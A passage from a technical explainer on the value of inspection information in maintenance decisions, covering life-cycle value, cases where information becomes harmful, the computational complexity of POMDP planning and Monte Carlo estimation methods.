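The net step value of the first inspection is $7.8-3=4.8$, which is 0.6 less than the whole programme is worth. That 0.6 is the net value of the second inspection to an agent that had skipped the first. An agent following the best plan never buys that second inspection, but the comparison that gives the 7.8 assumes it is available, so leaving out the 0.6 would understate the programme's worth.

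Li and Pozzi prove a general relation of this kind for free inspections. The life-cycle value is the expected discounted sum of the optimistic step values at the beliefs an agent passes through if it never inspects, plus any savings from acting differently when future inspections are available. In the example, the step values are 6.8 at the first belief and 3.6 at the second. Their sum, 10.4, equals the difference between never inspecting and inspecting free in both periods. Adding the values that each inspection would have alone gives $8.4+3.6=12$, which counts some savings twice.

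Another common shortcut is to compare an agent that always observes with one that never does. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, object that this hides how much the value of observing varies from one belief to another. For the two-period machine, always inspecting saves only $22.4-18.0=4.4$, because it includes a period-two inspection that is not worth its price. Laouar and colleagues instead compare observing with not observing at one belief at a time, using the same later value function in both cases. Their comparison has the same structure as the step value, but they use it to save computing time by deciding which observations a planning program can ignore.

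The life-cycle definition also covers permanent sensors. Andriotis and colleagues define the value of structural health monitoring as the expected cost with optional, paid inspections minus the expected cost with continuous free readings. An owner should pay at most this much for a monitoring system, including installation and upkeep. For a corroding port deck, they estimate the value at about 7% of the life-cycle cost. The value can be negative if the sensors are less accurate than the inspections they replace. It can't be negative if both are equally accurate, because an owner with sensors then gets for free any reading that an owner without them could buy.

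### Why an optimal agent cannot lose from information

The proof for one action carries over because $U_n$ is concave, like $L$. A complete plan for the remaining periods specifies what to do now and what to inspect and do after every later sequence of results. It has an expected cost in each starting state, and its cost at a belief is the average of these costs, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. $U_n$ is the lowest cost over all plans, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

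Jensen's inequality then rules out a negative value, as it did for a single action. Applying it again to the uncertainty that remains after an imperfect result shows that an imperfect inspection cannot be worth more than a perfect one. For the optimal policy,

$$0\le \mathrm{VoI}_n(b,e)\le \mathrm{VoPI}_n(b),$$

where $\mathrm{VoPI}_n$ is the step value of a perfect inspection. Andriotis and colleagues prove this for any policy with a concave value function (convex in their paper, which uses rewards) and then note that the optimal policy has one.

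The net step value of a particular inspection can be negative, as it is for a second inspection at a belief of 0.2. But the best available net value is never below zero, because the agent can always decline to inspect, which has a net value of zero. Song and colleagues give this as the reason the net values from their model cannot be negative.

Andriotis and colleagues extend the result to the life-cycle value by comparing Bellman equations. If the agent may not inspect in this period but may do so in every later one, its expected cost cannot fall, because it has lost an option whose best net value was at least zero. If inspections are also banned in the next period, the costs after this period are at least as high as before, so the total cost is too. Each further ban moves the total towards $V^{\text{def}}$ without ever lowering it, so $V^{\text{def}}\ge V$. The same argument, with free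 perfect inspections added one period at a time, shows that the life-cycle value is at most that of perfect information.

Perfect information here means seeing the true state in every period, without knowing how it will change. Its value is much easier to compute than the value of real inspections, because an agent that always sees the state doesn't have to track a belief about it. For the two-period machine, this upper bound is 10.4, compared with a net life-cycle value of 5.4. In the three-component system that Andriotis and colleagues analysed, perfect information was worth about 25% of the cost of the best policy without observations.

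They also state that the life-cycle values of real and of perfect inspections are both highest when the free observations carry no information. This is true of perfect inspections, which make any free signal redundant, but a free signal can either raise or lower the value of an imperfect one. In the single-decision example with a repair cost of 80, the 0.9/0.1 inspection was worth nothing because one alarm was not enough to justify a repair. If the agent also has a free sensor with the same error rates and independent errors, the inspection is worth 2.6, because two alarms raise the chance of damage to 0.95, which is enough to justify a repair.

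The proof compares agents that face the same decisions at the same times. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study what happens when an extra observation also means a longer wait. In each period, an agent guesses the current state and learns only whether the guess was right. At a final date, it must predict the state. If the process starts in its long-run distribution, postponing the final date to allow another observation never lowers the expected payoff, but it can do so from other starting beliefs. For example, a machine is certainly sound just after a perfect repair, so an agent asked about its condition today will be right. An agent that inspects the machine today but must predict its condition next month may be wrong. The delay causes this loss, and an agent predicting at the same later date with one observation fewer would do no better.

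### When better information raises costs

Everything above assumes that the agent can choose the best action for its belief. Maintenance rules in practice are often simpler, and Andriotis and colleagues tested one simple type on their three-component system. Each component can be in one of three conditions, and a repair costs 12, 18 or 30 depending on how worn the component is. Under this type of rule, the agent decides on a repair from the latest reading alone and treats all the components alike. Andriotis and colleagues found the best such rule for free readings that are right 96% of the time, and again for perfect readings.

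With both imperfect and perfect readings, the best rule was to repair a component when the reading showed the worst condition and otherwise to leave it alone. The expected life-cycle cost was 665.09 with the imperfect readings and 665.94 with the perfect ones, so perfect information had a small negative value. The increase is only about 0.13%, but simulation error is an unlikely explanation because the 99% confidence intervals were about 0.22.

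An unrestricted agent could not have lost in this way, because it could have added random errors to the perfect readings and behaved as before. The restricted rule does not allow this because it ties each reading to a fixed response. Andriotis and colleagues attribute the loss to the suboptimal policy but do not explain it further. One plausible explanation is that some wrong readings happened to be useful. When a half-worn component reads as fully worn, the agent repairs it for 18, before it reaches the condition in which a repair costs 30. With perfect readings these early repairs stop, and nothing else in the rule triggers them.

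Forced responses can make information harmful even when there is only one decision. With a repair cost of 80, the agent in the earlier example prefers to run the machine even after an alarm, when the chance of damage is 0.69 and running costs 69.2 on average. Suppose a regulator requires a repair whenever the chance of damage is above 0.5. An alarm then forces the agent to spend 80, which is 10.8 more than the expected cost of running the machine. The probability of an alarm is 0.26, so the inspection has a value of $-2.8$. The agent should refuse it even if it is free, and would pay up to 2.8 to avoid it.

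The same loss can arise without a regulator. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which deals with agents that lack definite probabilities, identifies the ability to ignore a signal as the key condition for free information to be harmless. A maintenance contract that requires a repair after every alarm removes that ability, and this agent would lose the same 2.8. It would also lose 2.8 if it overreacted to the alarm, put the chance of damage at 0.85, and chose the repair itself. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) reports that agents who underreact to information are never worse off than they would be without it, but that any agent who overreacts can suffer arbitrarily large losses in some decision problems.

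One person may also pay for information that someone else acts on. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) analyses a monitored structure whose owner and manager have different attitudes to risk. The value of monitoring becomes negative for the owner when the manager responds to the readings by forcing on her an action the owner would not have chosen.

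Li and Pozzi study the regulator's case over an infinite horizon. The component can be intact, damaged or failed, and everyone sees a failure immediately. A repair costs the agent half as much as a failure, but society puts the cost of a repair at only a quarter of the cost of a failure. The regulator therefore requires a repair when the probability of damage reaches 35%, while the agent on its own would wait until about 60%. The agent decides whether to collect extra readings, which are very noisy, but it must share the results with the regulator.

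Under this rule the agent's expected future cost jumps upwards at a 35% probability of damage, where the compulsory repair begins. For an agent just below the threshold, a reading might lower the probability a little, which changes almost nothing, or raise it past the threshold, which triggers a repair that the agent considers premature. If no more readings will follow, one reading at this point is worth about $-0.08$, a loss of 8% of the cost of a failure. The value is negative at every belief below the threshold. Li and Pozzi also averaged the value over the beliefs that the process visits in the long run. If readings are always available in future, the average is $-0.008$ for a single reading and $-0.16$ for a permanent flow of them.

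Just above the threshold, the distortion is reversed. The agent has to repair unless a reading lowers its estimated probability of damage below 35%, so even a barely informative reading is valuable if it might do that. The agent would pay far more for such a reading than it would without the regulation, which Li and Pozzi call overvaluation.

The jump makes the value function non-concave. Li and Pozzi show that if a policy's value function is not concave, the value of information is negative for at least one belief and one possible inspection. Together with the proof by Andriotis and colleagues, this means that no inspection can have a negative step value at any belief if and only if the value function is concave.

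These losses fall on the agent. For society, the readings in Li and Pozzi's model still have a non-negative value, because the imposed policy is optimal for society's costs. The regulator can also reduce the agent's reason to avoid readings by adjusting the rule to the information available. When noisy readings are always available, the best threshold for society rises from 35% to 44%, and with more accurate readings to 52%, closer to the 60% that the agent would choose. Li and Pozzi found that the agent had less to lose from information under these adjusted thresholds than under the fixed one.

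## Why the exact calculation grows out of reach

The two-period machine needed only a few lines of arithmetic. The same recursion is exact for any number of periods and components, but the arithmetic grows so quickly that even a modest inspection problem can be too large for a computer to solve exactly. Each further period multiplies the number of sequences of choices and results that the agent has to consider, and each further component multiplies the number of states, choices and results within a single period. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, call the first effect the curse of history and the second the curse of dimensionality. They note that the two often act independently, so a machine with only two states can still be hard to plan for over a long horizon.

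Suppose the agent has four choices in each period, because it either runs the machine or repairs it, and orders either a visual or an ultrasonic inspection for the end of the period. Either inspection gives one of three results: no crack, a small crack or a large one. Most planning papers also have the agent act first and observe afterwards, and this order makes the counting simpler.

### The tree of possible futures

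The most direct way to value an inspection is to draw every possible future as a tree. Four choices with three results each lead from the present belief to 12 new beliefs after one period, 144 after two and $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, after ten. A computer that handled a million beliefs a second would need 17 hours for ten periods and more than three months for twelve. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, put the work for $n$ periods at the order of

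$$(|A|\,|Z|)^n\,|S|^2,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of choices, $|Z|$ the number of results and $|S|$ the number of states. The last factor is there because updating a belief can involve every pair of an old state and a new one.

Stopping the tree early reduces the calculation, but a small error bound can still require a very large tree. If the agent stops after $n$ periods and uses a rough estimate of all later costs, its error is at most $\gamma^n$ times the worst error in that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.95, ten periods reduce this bound by only 40%. Reducing it to a tenth takes 45 periods, and a tree that deep has more than $10^{48}$ branches.

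The same growth occurs when engineers plan all of a structure's inspections at the start of its life. In *Holistic Value of Information Computation Methods for Informed Structural Integrity Management*, Zou, Faber and colleagues consider inspections with up to three results and three possible responses to a crack: leaving it, grinding it or welding it. With $n$ inspections there are $3^n$ sequences of results, and for each one they compare $3^n$ sequences of responses. That makes 729 comparisons for three inspections and about 3.5 billion for ten. Each comparison needs its own failure probability. In their example of a ship's plate, which has at most three inspections with two results each, they estimated these probabilities from five million random samples. Their general formula also picks the whole sequence of responses after the whole sequence of results, so an early repair can depend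 on the result of a later inspection. The formula will tend to overstate the value of the inspections, because a real decision-maker would not yet know that result.

### Plans as straight lines

A tree gives the value at one starting belief. A full policy has to cover every belief, and there are infinitely many. Sondik found a finite way to describe the value function in 1971, using the fact that a complete plan's expected cost is linear in the belief. The list of the plan's expected costs, one for each starting state, is its alpha-vector. If $\Gamma_n$ is the set of alpha-vectors for all plans that cover $n$ periods, then

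$$V_n(b)=\min_{\alpha\in\Gamma_n}\sum_{s\in S}\alpha(s)\,b(s).$$

With two states, each alpha-vector is a straight line over the probability of damage, and the value function follows whichever line is lowest.

In the last period of the two-period machine, running has the cost vector $(0,40)$, with the cost for a sound machine first, and repairing has $(30,30)$. Inspecting at a cost of 3 and repairing only if the machine is damaged has $(3,33)$. The lowest line changes at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.9, the same thresholds as before. In three other plans, the agent pays for the inspection and then ignores the result or does the opposite of what it suggests. Repairing a sound machine and running a damaged one, for example, has the vector $(33,43)$. Each of these plans costs more than some other plan in both states, so the agent can delete its vector. Deleting vectors that are never the lowest is called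 pruning.

When the agent adds a period at the start, a new plan consists of a choice for today and, for each result that might follow, one of the old plans. Before pruning, the number of vectors is therefore

$$|\Gamma_n|=|A|\,|\Gamma_{n-1}|^{|Z|}.$$

With four choices and three results, it reaches about $10^{24}$ in four periods:

| Periods | Beliefs at the end of the tree | Points at which a plan must specify a choice | Plans, or alpha-vectors before pruning |
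|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 144 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 13 | 67 million |
| 4 | 20,736 | 40 | about $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 62 billion | 29,524 | about $10^{17{,}775}$ |

A plan has to specify a choice after every sequence of results, so the number of decision points roughly triples with each period. Each decision point multiplies the number of possible plans by four. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes this growth as double exponential in time. The tree grows more slowly because it starts from a known belief, so the agent can keep the best choice at each later belief and discard the other three. A set of alpha-vectors has to keep every plan that might be best at some belief.

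Pruning removes many of the vectors. The agent can prune after every period because, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes, a vector that is worse than another in every state never contributes to later sets either. In the last period of the example, the inspection result arrives too late to use, so the two plans with the more expensive inspection drop out. The next set then has $4\times2^3=32$ vectors instead of 256. But pruning also takes computation, because a vector may be beaten by different vectors at different beliefs. To check whether it is beaten at every belief, the agent must solve a linear programme with a variable for every state and a constraint for every other vector. Pineau and colleagues report that with clever pruning the number of vectors often seems to grow only singly exponentially. Their own point-based method keeps vectors only for a limited set of beliefs.

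### Several components at once

Suppose an owner looks after ten components, each in one of three conditions. The components have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ joint states. With four choices for each component, the owner has $4^{10}$, or about a million, joint choices in every period, and the inspection results can form 59,049 combinations. A single period therefore has $4^{10}\times 3^{10}=12^{10}$ branches, as many as ten periods with one component.

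The size of the state space causes trouble even before planning starts. One alpha-vector now lists 59,049 costs, and a full table of transition probabilities for one joint choice has about 3.5 billion entries. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) warns that handling even one vector may be intractable in a complex system. It also describes a partial remedy. If each component depends directly on only a few others, a program can store the probabilities and vectors compactly, for example in decision trees that group states with the same cost.

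In the best case, the owner can solve ten separate problems with three states each. This is possible if the components deteriorate independently, the total cost is the sum of their individual costs, and each inspection gives information about only one component. A shared repair budget, correlated damage, or a system that fails only when certain components fail together prevents this separation.

Updating the belief is usually easier than computing the optimal policy. Pineau and colleagues point out that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, while computing exactly optimal policies appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

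### Whether a faster method could exist

These counts show that two particular methods are slow. Complexity theory addresses whether any method could be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, as Ross and colleagues report. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning is in this class because a program can explore the tree one path at a time and store only the beliefs on the current path. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one, so a fast method for POMDPs would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

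The problem is harder in principle with an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that infinite-horizon planning is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some policy does better than a given threshold, even with unlimited time and memory. With discounting, a long enough finite horizon gives the lowest cost to any accuracy the agent wants, which settles the question unless that cost exactly equals the threshold. Undecidability therefore doesn't affect an owner who wants the cost to the nearest pound, but the calculation still grows as shown in the table.

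### Valuing and choosing a set of tests

The exact calculation can be hard even with a single round of tests. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, study an agent that buys a set of tests and then acts on the results. In the simplest version, the tests err independently given the hidden condition (a naive Bayes model). Preposterior analysis must go through every pattern of results, and 20 pass-or-fail tests have about a million. If the tests are identical, the agent needs only the number of failures, which leaves 21 cases. For tests that differ, Krause and Guestrin prove that computing the value of the set is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting a puzzle's solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check.

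The standard puzzle is a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true". A solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A simpler construction than the one in their proof shows how valuing tests can amount to counting these solutions.

Given a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of three variables each, we can construct a machine with one test for each variable, which reads "true" or "false". The machine is equally likely to be sound or to have any one of $m$ faults. If it is sound, every test reads at random. Fault $j$ forces the tests for the three variables in clause $j$ to give the readings that make the clause false, and leaves the other tests random. A repair costs 1. Running the machine costs nothing if it is sound and 2 if it has a fault.

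Without the tests, the agent repairs. If the readings break a clause, the matching fault is eight times as likely as a sound machine, so the agent still repairs. If the readings satisfy every clause, no fault could have produced them, so the agent runs the machine and saves 1. The value of the tests is therefore the probability of getting such readings:

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\times\frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n}.$$

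Anyone who could quickly compute this value could quickly count the solutions.

The same example shows why approximation can be hard. The value is zero if the formula has no solution and positive if it has one. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two, or even a million, would also have to be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would show whether a solution exists. Deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, and P is the class that a computer can answer quickly. Krause and Guestrin conclude that no fast method can approximate the value to within any factor unless P equals NP.

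Choosing the best set of tests is harder still. They prove that it is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete in polytrees, which are networks of related variables without loops. In problems of this class, even checking a proposed answer can require counting. In their proof, the agent has two rival tests for each variable in the first half of a formula, one that can prove the variable true and one that can prove it false, so choosing a test amounts to setting the variable. To value the chosen tests, the agent must find out whether most settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula. Letting the agent choose each test after seeing the earlier results does not make the problem easier in general.

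### The largest possible gain from perfect information

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) studies a different quantity with a similar name. It compares the best expected payoff with perfect information to the best without it, and looks for the largest ratio that any table of non-negative payoffs could produce, rather than taking the payoffs as given.

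In their example, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Suppose the buyer gets 1 for buying a good car or declining a lemon, and 0 otherwise. The buyer expects 0.5 without an inspection and 1 with a perfect one. The ratio is 2, and no other payoffs give a higher one. The ordinary value of information is the difference between the two expected payoffs when the payoffs are known, which here is 0.5. If every payoff were ten times larger, the difference would be 5 but the ratio would still be 2. Changing signs does not turn the result into one about costs, because a ratio of costs behaves differently from a ratio of payoffs.

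Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether this largest ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. They translate the maximum coverage problem, which asks how many items a limited number of sets can cover, into a decision problem whose largest ratio equals the best coverage. The proof applies even when the input contains the whole decision tree. If the payoffs were known, the agent could work backwards through the tree and find both expected payoffs in time that grows only moderately with the tree's size, so the difficulty comes from searching over payoffs. The ratio could help someone who must design a monitoring system before knowing what failures and repairs will cost. The evidence that valuing an inspection is hard when costs are known comes from the theorems of Krause and Guestrin, not from this proof.

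### Cases that stay manageable

Berker and colleagues also give a method that is fast when the agent never confuses more than a few situations. They call a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart an information set. Apart from a factor that grows moderately with the size of the tree, the running time is the sum over information sets of

$$(1+\text{number of actions})^{\text{number of situations in the set}}.$$

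With four actions, a set of three situations contributes 125 to the sum and a set of 20 contributes about 95 trillion. The tree still grows exponentially with the number of periods, so this method does not remove the curse of history.

Krause and Guestrin found a more useful exception for planning inspections over time. They consider a chain, in which each period's condition depends directly only on the condition in the period before, and assume that an inspection reveals the condition exactly. Once the agent has seen the condition in period 40, nothing it learned in the first 39 periods helps it predict period 41. The observation therefore splits the chain into two parts that the agent can deal with separately.

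Let $W_m(i,x)$ be the lowest expected cost after period $i$ if an inspection in that period showed condition $x$ and the agent may buy $m$ more. Let $D(i,x,j)$ be the expected cost of the periods between $i$ and $j$ when the agent acts on that reading alone, and let $k$ be the price of an inspection. Written in costs, the recursion for an agent that can use only past readings is

$$W_m(i,x)=\min\Bigl\{D(i,x,N{+}1),\ \min_{j>i}\Bigl[D(i,x,j)+k+\sum_y \Pr(y\text{ at }j\mid x\text{ at }i)\bigl(\min_a C(y,a)+W_{m-1}(j,y)\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

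The agent either stops inspecting or picks the next period $j$ in which to inspect. If it picks $j$, it averages over the possible readings, and the same problem starts again from $j$. It needs to remember only the last reading and the number of inspections left.

For $N$ periods, $d$ possible conditions and a budget of $B$ inspections, Krause and Guestrin show that finding an optimal plan takes about $d^3 B N^3/6$ evaluations of an expected payoff. With 120 months, three conditions and ten inspections, that is about 78 million evaluations, which a computer can do easily. There are about 116 trillion ways to choose ten months out of 120, and that count excludes plans in which later inspections depend on earlier results.

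The method's assumptions limit its use in maintenance. In the model, an action affects only the cost of its own period, so a repair cannot improve next month's condition. A noisy inspection does not split the chain, because earlier readings still help the agent judge whether the latest one is right. Krause and Guestrin cite later work by Radovilsky, Shattah and Shimony that handles noisy readings, but its guarantees are approximate, not exact. The problem becomes NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete again with just two dependent chains, such as two sensors with correlated readings, because information can then pass around an observed point through the other chain.

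The idea behind the split can still work when the agent makes repairs. One example is the two-state machine with perfect inspections, no free signals and a sound start. The agent's belief depends only on how long ago it last knew the machine was sound, unless it has found damage that it has not yet repaired. Over 120 months it can therefore hold little more than 120 different beliefs, even though the tree has vastly more paths. This saves work only if the agent's program reuses its analysis of a belief it has already reached. Ross and colleagues note that most tree-search programs do not, and analyse each repeated belief from scratch.

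### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness theorem describes how the worst problems in a family behave as they grow, and a particular bridge or machine may be far from the worst case. Planning is undecidable in general for infinite-horizon problems and PSPACE-complete for finite-horizon ones, but Andriotis and colleagues used point-based methods to find good policies for their three-component system, which has an infinite horizon, and their port deck, which has a finite one.

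The two-period machine is another example. It has 156 complete plans, counting every way to inspect and react, but only three alpha-vectors remain after pruning. Each belongs to a plan with a different first action: running the machine, inspecting it, or repairing it. With a third period there are 97,656 plans, and again only three vectors remain. This machine is unusually simple because it has only two states and its inspections are perfect. A larger system with noisy inspections will normally have many more vectors left after pruning.

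The theorem about approximation also covers only errors measured as a ratio to the true value. In the construction with the faults and the formula, the tests can be worth as little as one solution's share of $2^n$ patterns, which with 50 tests is less than a millionth of a billionth of the price of a repair. Telling this value apart from zero may be extremely hard, but no owner would pay for the tests in either case. An owner usually needs the value only to within a fixed amount of money, and Krause and Guestrin point out that a moderate number of random samples can achieve that.

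## Estimating the value by random simulation

Random simulation, usually called Monte Carlo, estimates the value of information by replacing the exact sums in its definition with averages over random samples. The two-state machine does not need it, but a real weld may have a dozen uncertain properties, such as its initial crack depth and the loads it will carry. Engineers use a computer model to find what each combination of these properties would cost. There are too many combinations to list, so a computer draws some at random, runs the cost model on each, and averages the results.

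### Nested Monte Carlo

The most direct version follows preposterior analysis step by step:

1. Draw a state from the agent's current belief.
2. Draw a result that the inspection might give in that state.
3. Draw many states from the posterior that follows from that result.
4. Run the cost model on each of these states and average, to estimate the expected cost of each action.
5. Keep the lowest of these averages.
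6. Repeat for many results, average the lowest costs, and subtract this from the lowest expected cost without the inspection.

The method is called nested because the average in step 4 sits inside the average in step 6. With 1,000 results and 1,000 posterior draws for each, it needs a million model runs, or a million per action if a run covers only one action. If a run takes a second, a million runs take nearly twelve days.

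Step 3 can be difficult in itself. It is easy to simulate a result from a known state but often hard to draw states given a result (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019, *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information*). When it is hard, analysts usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible states in random steps and adds to the computing time.

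*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that an inspection with only a few possible results does not need nesting, because the analyst can treat each result as a separate problem. If the inspection gives either an alarm or a clear result, 1,000 posterior draws for each require 2,000 model runs in total. The nested version would repeat each calculation about 500 times. Nesting becomes necessary when the result is continuous, such as a crack depth, or when several readings have too many combinations to list.

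### Why noise makes an inspection look useful

Suppose the machine has a 0.3 chance of damage, a failure costs 100 and a repair costs 30. Running and repairing then both have an expected cost of 30. Suppose also that the inspection gives alarms at random, so it is worthless.

After each simulated result, the computer draws, say, 100 machines from the posterior and counts the damaged ones. If it happens to draw 25, it estimates the cost of running at 25, chooses to run, and records 25. If it draws 35, it chooses to repair and records 30. Errors in one direction lower the recorded cost and errors in the other direction leave it unchanged, so the average falls below 30 and the inspection appears to save money:

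| Posterior draws per result | Average estimate of a value that is really zero |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 |

The 21 in the first row is the value of perfect information at this belief, because with a single posterior draw the computer picks the best action for one known state, as an agent with perfect information would. In any problem of this kind, using too few draws moves the estimate away from the true value and towards the value of perfect information.

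Rainforth and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show the direction of the bias. The minimum of several estimated costs is a concave function of those costs, so random errors in the estimates can only lower the minimum on average.

Simulating more results does not remove the bias. With 100 draws for each of a million results, the estimate would settle very close to 1.8, and its small standard error would not reflect the bias. One check is to choose the action using half of the posterior draws and estimate its cost using the other half. For the worthless inspection, this gives zero on average. In general it underestimates the value, because noise in the first half sometimes leads to the wrong action, so on average the two estimates lie on either side of the true value.

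The bias is serious only when two actions have nearly the same cost after an inspection result. At a starting belief of 0.2, the costs are far apart after either result of the 0.9/0.1 inspection. The cost of running is 69.2 after an alarm and 2.7 after a clear result, while a repair costs 30. With ten posterior draws, the estimate overstates the value of this inspection by less than 0.01.

### How fast the error shrinks

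Let $N$ be the number of simulated results, $M$ the number of posterior draws for each, and $T=NM$ the total number of model runs. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most of the order of

$$\frac1N+\frac1M.$$

The first term comes from random variation between results, and the second covers the error in the estimated costs, including the bias. For a fixed budget, this bound is smallest when $N$ and $M$ grow in proportion, and it then falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the typical error takes 16 times as many runs, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

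The error often falls faster than this. When few results leave the agent close to a tie, the bias usually falls as $1/M$, so its square falls as $1/M^2$. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the same $1/M$ rate for a related problem, estimating how often an expected loss exceeds a limit. The best split then makes $N$ proportional to $M^2$, and halving the error takes eight times as many runs. A million runs might be split into 10,000 results with 100 draws each, instead of 1,000 results with 1,000 draws each.

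These rules apply to very large budgets. In a test problem with a known answer, Rainforth and colleagues found that the best split of ten million runs was about 16,000 results with 630 draws each, but the rule $N=M^2$ gives about 46,000 with 215. The best split also differed from problem to problem, so a short trial with several splits is sensible.

### Replacing the inner simulation

Most of the faster methods come from health economics, where the measurement is a clinical trial and the action is choosing a treatment. The calculation is the same as for one inspection before one action, except that the goal is to maximise net benefit instead of minimising cost.

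Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) replace the posterior draws with regression in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*. Their method simulates many pairs of a state and a result and runs the cost model once for each pair, so a thousand pairs need a thousand model runs instead of a million. It then fits a curve that predicts the cost of each action from the result. This works because the posterior expected cost is the average cost among states that produce a given result, and regression estimates such averages. For the machine, the regression averages the cost of running it within each group of simulated machines, which gives about 69 for those with alarms and 2.7 for those without. If the result is a measured crack depth, the regression fits a smooth curve through the simulated costs.

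The method assumes that a few numbers can summarise the result and that the curve has roughly the right shape. A curve flexible enough to pass through every simulated cost would again give the value of perfect information, for the same reason that a single posterior draw does. In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019) found that the choice of summary also mattered when they tested the method on a trial that measured patients' quality of life. The ordinary mean and variance gave wrong values, but a pair of geometric means gave accurate ones.

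Nicolas Menzies's importance-weighting method draws one set of states from the current belief and reuses it for every result, giving more weight to the states under which that result is more likely. This avoids posterior sampling and new model runs, but it needs enough of the original states to be plausible after each result. A very informative measurement leaves nearly all the weight on a handful of states. This caused the method to give a wrong value for a study of 1,500 people in Heath and colleagues' colorectal cancer example.

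Moment matching, which Heath developed with Ioanna Manolopoulou and Gianluca Baio, starts from the expected costs the agent would face if it knew the measured quantity exactly. It shrinks their distribution towards the mean until the spread matches that of the posterior expected costs. A nested simulation with only 30 to 50 results estimates the right spread. The method assumes that the two distributions have the same shape, but they don't for the two-state machine. With perfect knowledge, the cost of running is 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise zero. Shrinking this distribution gives 78 with probability 0.2 and 5.4 otherwise, whereas the inspection gives 69.2 with probability 0.26 and 2.7 otherwise. The method therefore estimates the inspection's value as 9.7 instead of 10.2.

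A fourth method, the Gaussian approximation, shrinks the uncertain quantity itself instead of the costs. If the agent's present knowledge is equivalent to $n_0$ observations and the study would add $n$, the variance of the posterior mean is $n/(n+n_0)$ times the present variance. The computer then finds the costs from a fitted curve. Once $n_0$ is known, the analyst can value a study of any size with little extra computation. Finding $n_0$ sometimes required a nested simulation, but *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* (2024) does it by regression. In the paper's three simplest tests, regression took less than a thousandth of the time and came within 6% of the exact $n_0$.

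### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Hironaka and colleagues keep the nested structure but devote most of the computation to rough estimates that are quick to compute. They begin with a large number of results and only 16 inner draws for each. They then estimate how much the answer would change with 32 draws, then with 64, and so on, and add these corrections to the rough estimate. The corrections shrink as the number of draws grows, so the ones that take more computation can be estimated from far fewer results.

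To estimate a correction, the computer splits a set of draws into two halves and subtracts the average of the halves' lowest costs from the lowest cost for the full set. Suppose a repair costs 30 and the estimated cost of running is 60 from one half and 80 from the other. The full set gives 70, so repair is cheaper in all three cases and the correction is zero. If the halves instead give 25 and 35, the full set gives 30. The halves' lowest costs are then 25 and 30, which average 27.5, so the correction is 2.5. Sizeable corrections therefore come mainly from inspection results that leave repairing and running close in expected cost.

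The computation needed to reach a typical error $\varepsilon$ grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as for an ordinary average, provided that the costs are bounded, near-ties are rare, and the costs of the best two actions separate steadily as the result moves away from a tie. The worthless inspection above breaks these assumptions because every result leaves the agent exactly at a tie. The method also weights draws from the current belief instead of sampling from the posterior, so a very informative measurement again causes trouble unless the analyst draws more of the states that fit the result.

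### Rare failures

Well-maintained structures pose another problem, because ordinary sampling rarely produces a failure. Early failures are the most expensive, but Straub's steel component has only about a 0.007% chance of failing in its first five years, so 10,000 random components would include fewer than one such failure on average.

Straub borrows a solution from structural reliability analysis, which calculates small failure probabilities. For each of four periods, the method first finds the most likely combination of initial crack depth and stress that would cause failure. It then draws most of its samples near these four points and the rest near the typical values. To correct for the over-represented failures, it weights each sample by its true probability density divided by the density it was drawn from. Like Menzies, Straub reuses the same states for every possible reading, so extra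 readings need no extra model runs.

The method becomes inefficient with many uncertain properties. Straub expects that in most applications the analyst can identify the most influential ones beforehand and keep fewer than ten.

### Measured errors and computing times

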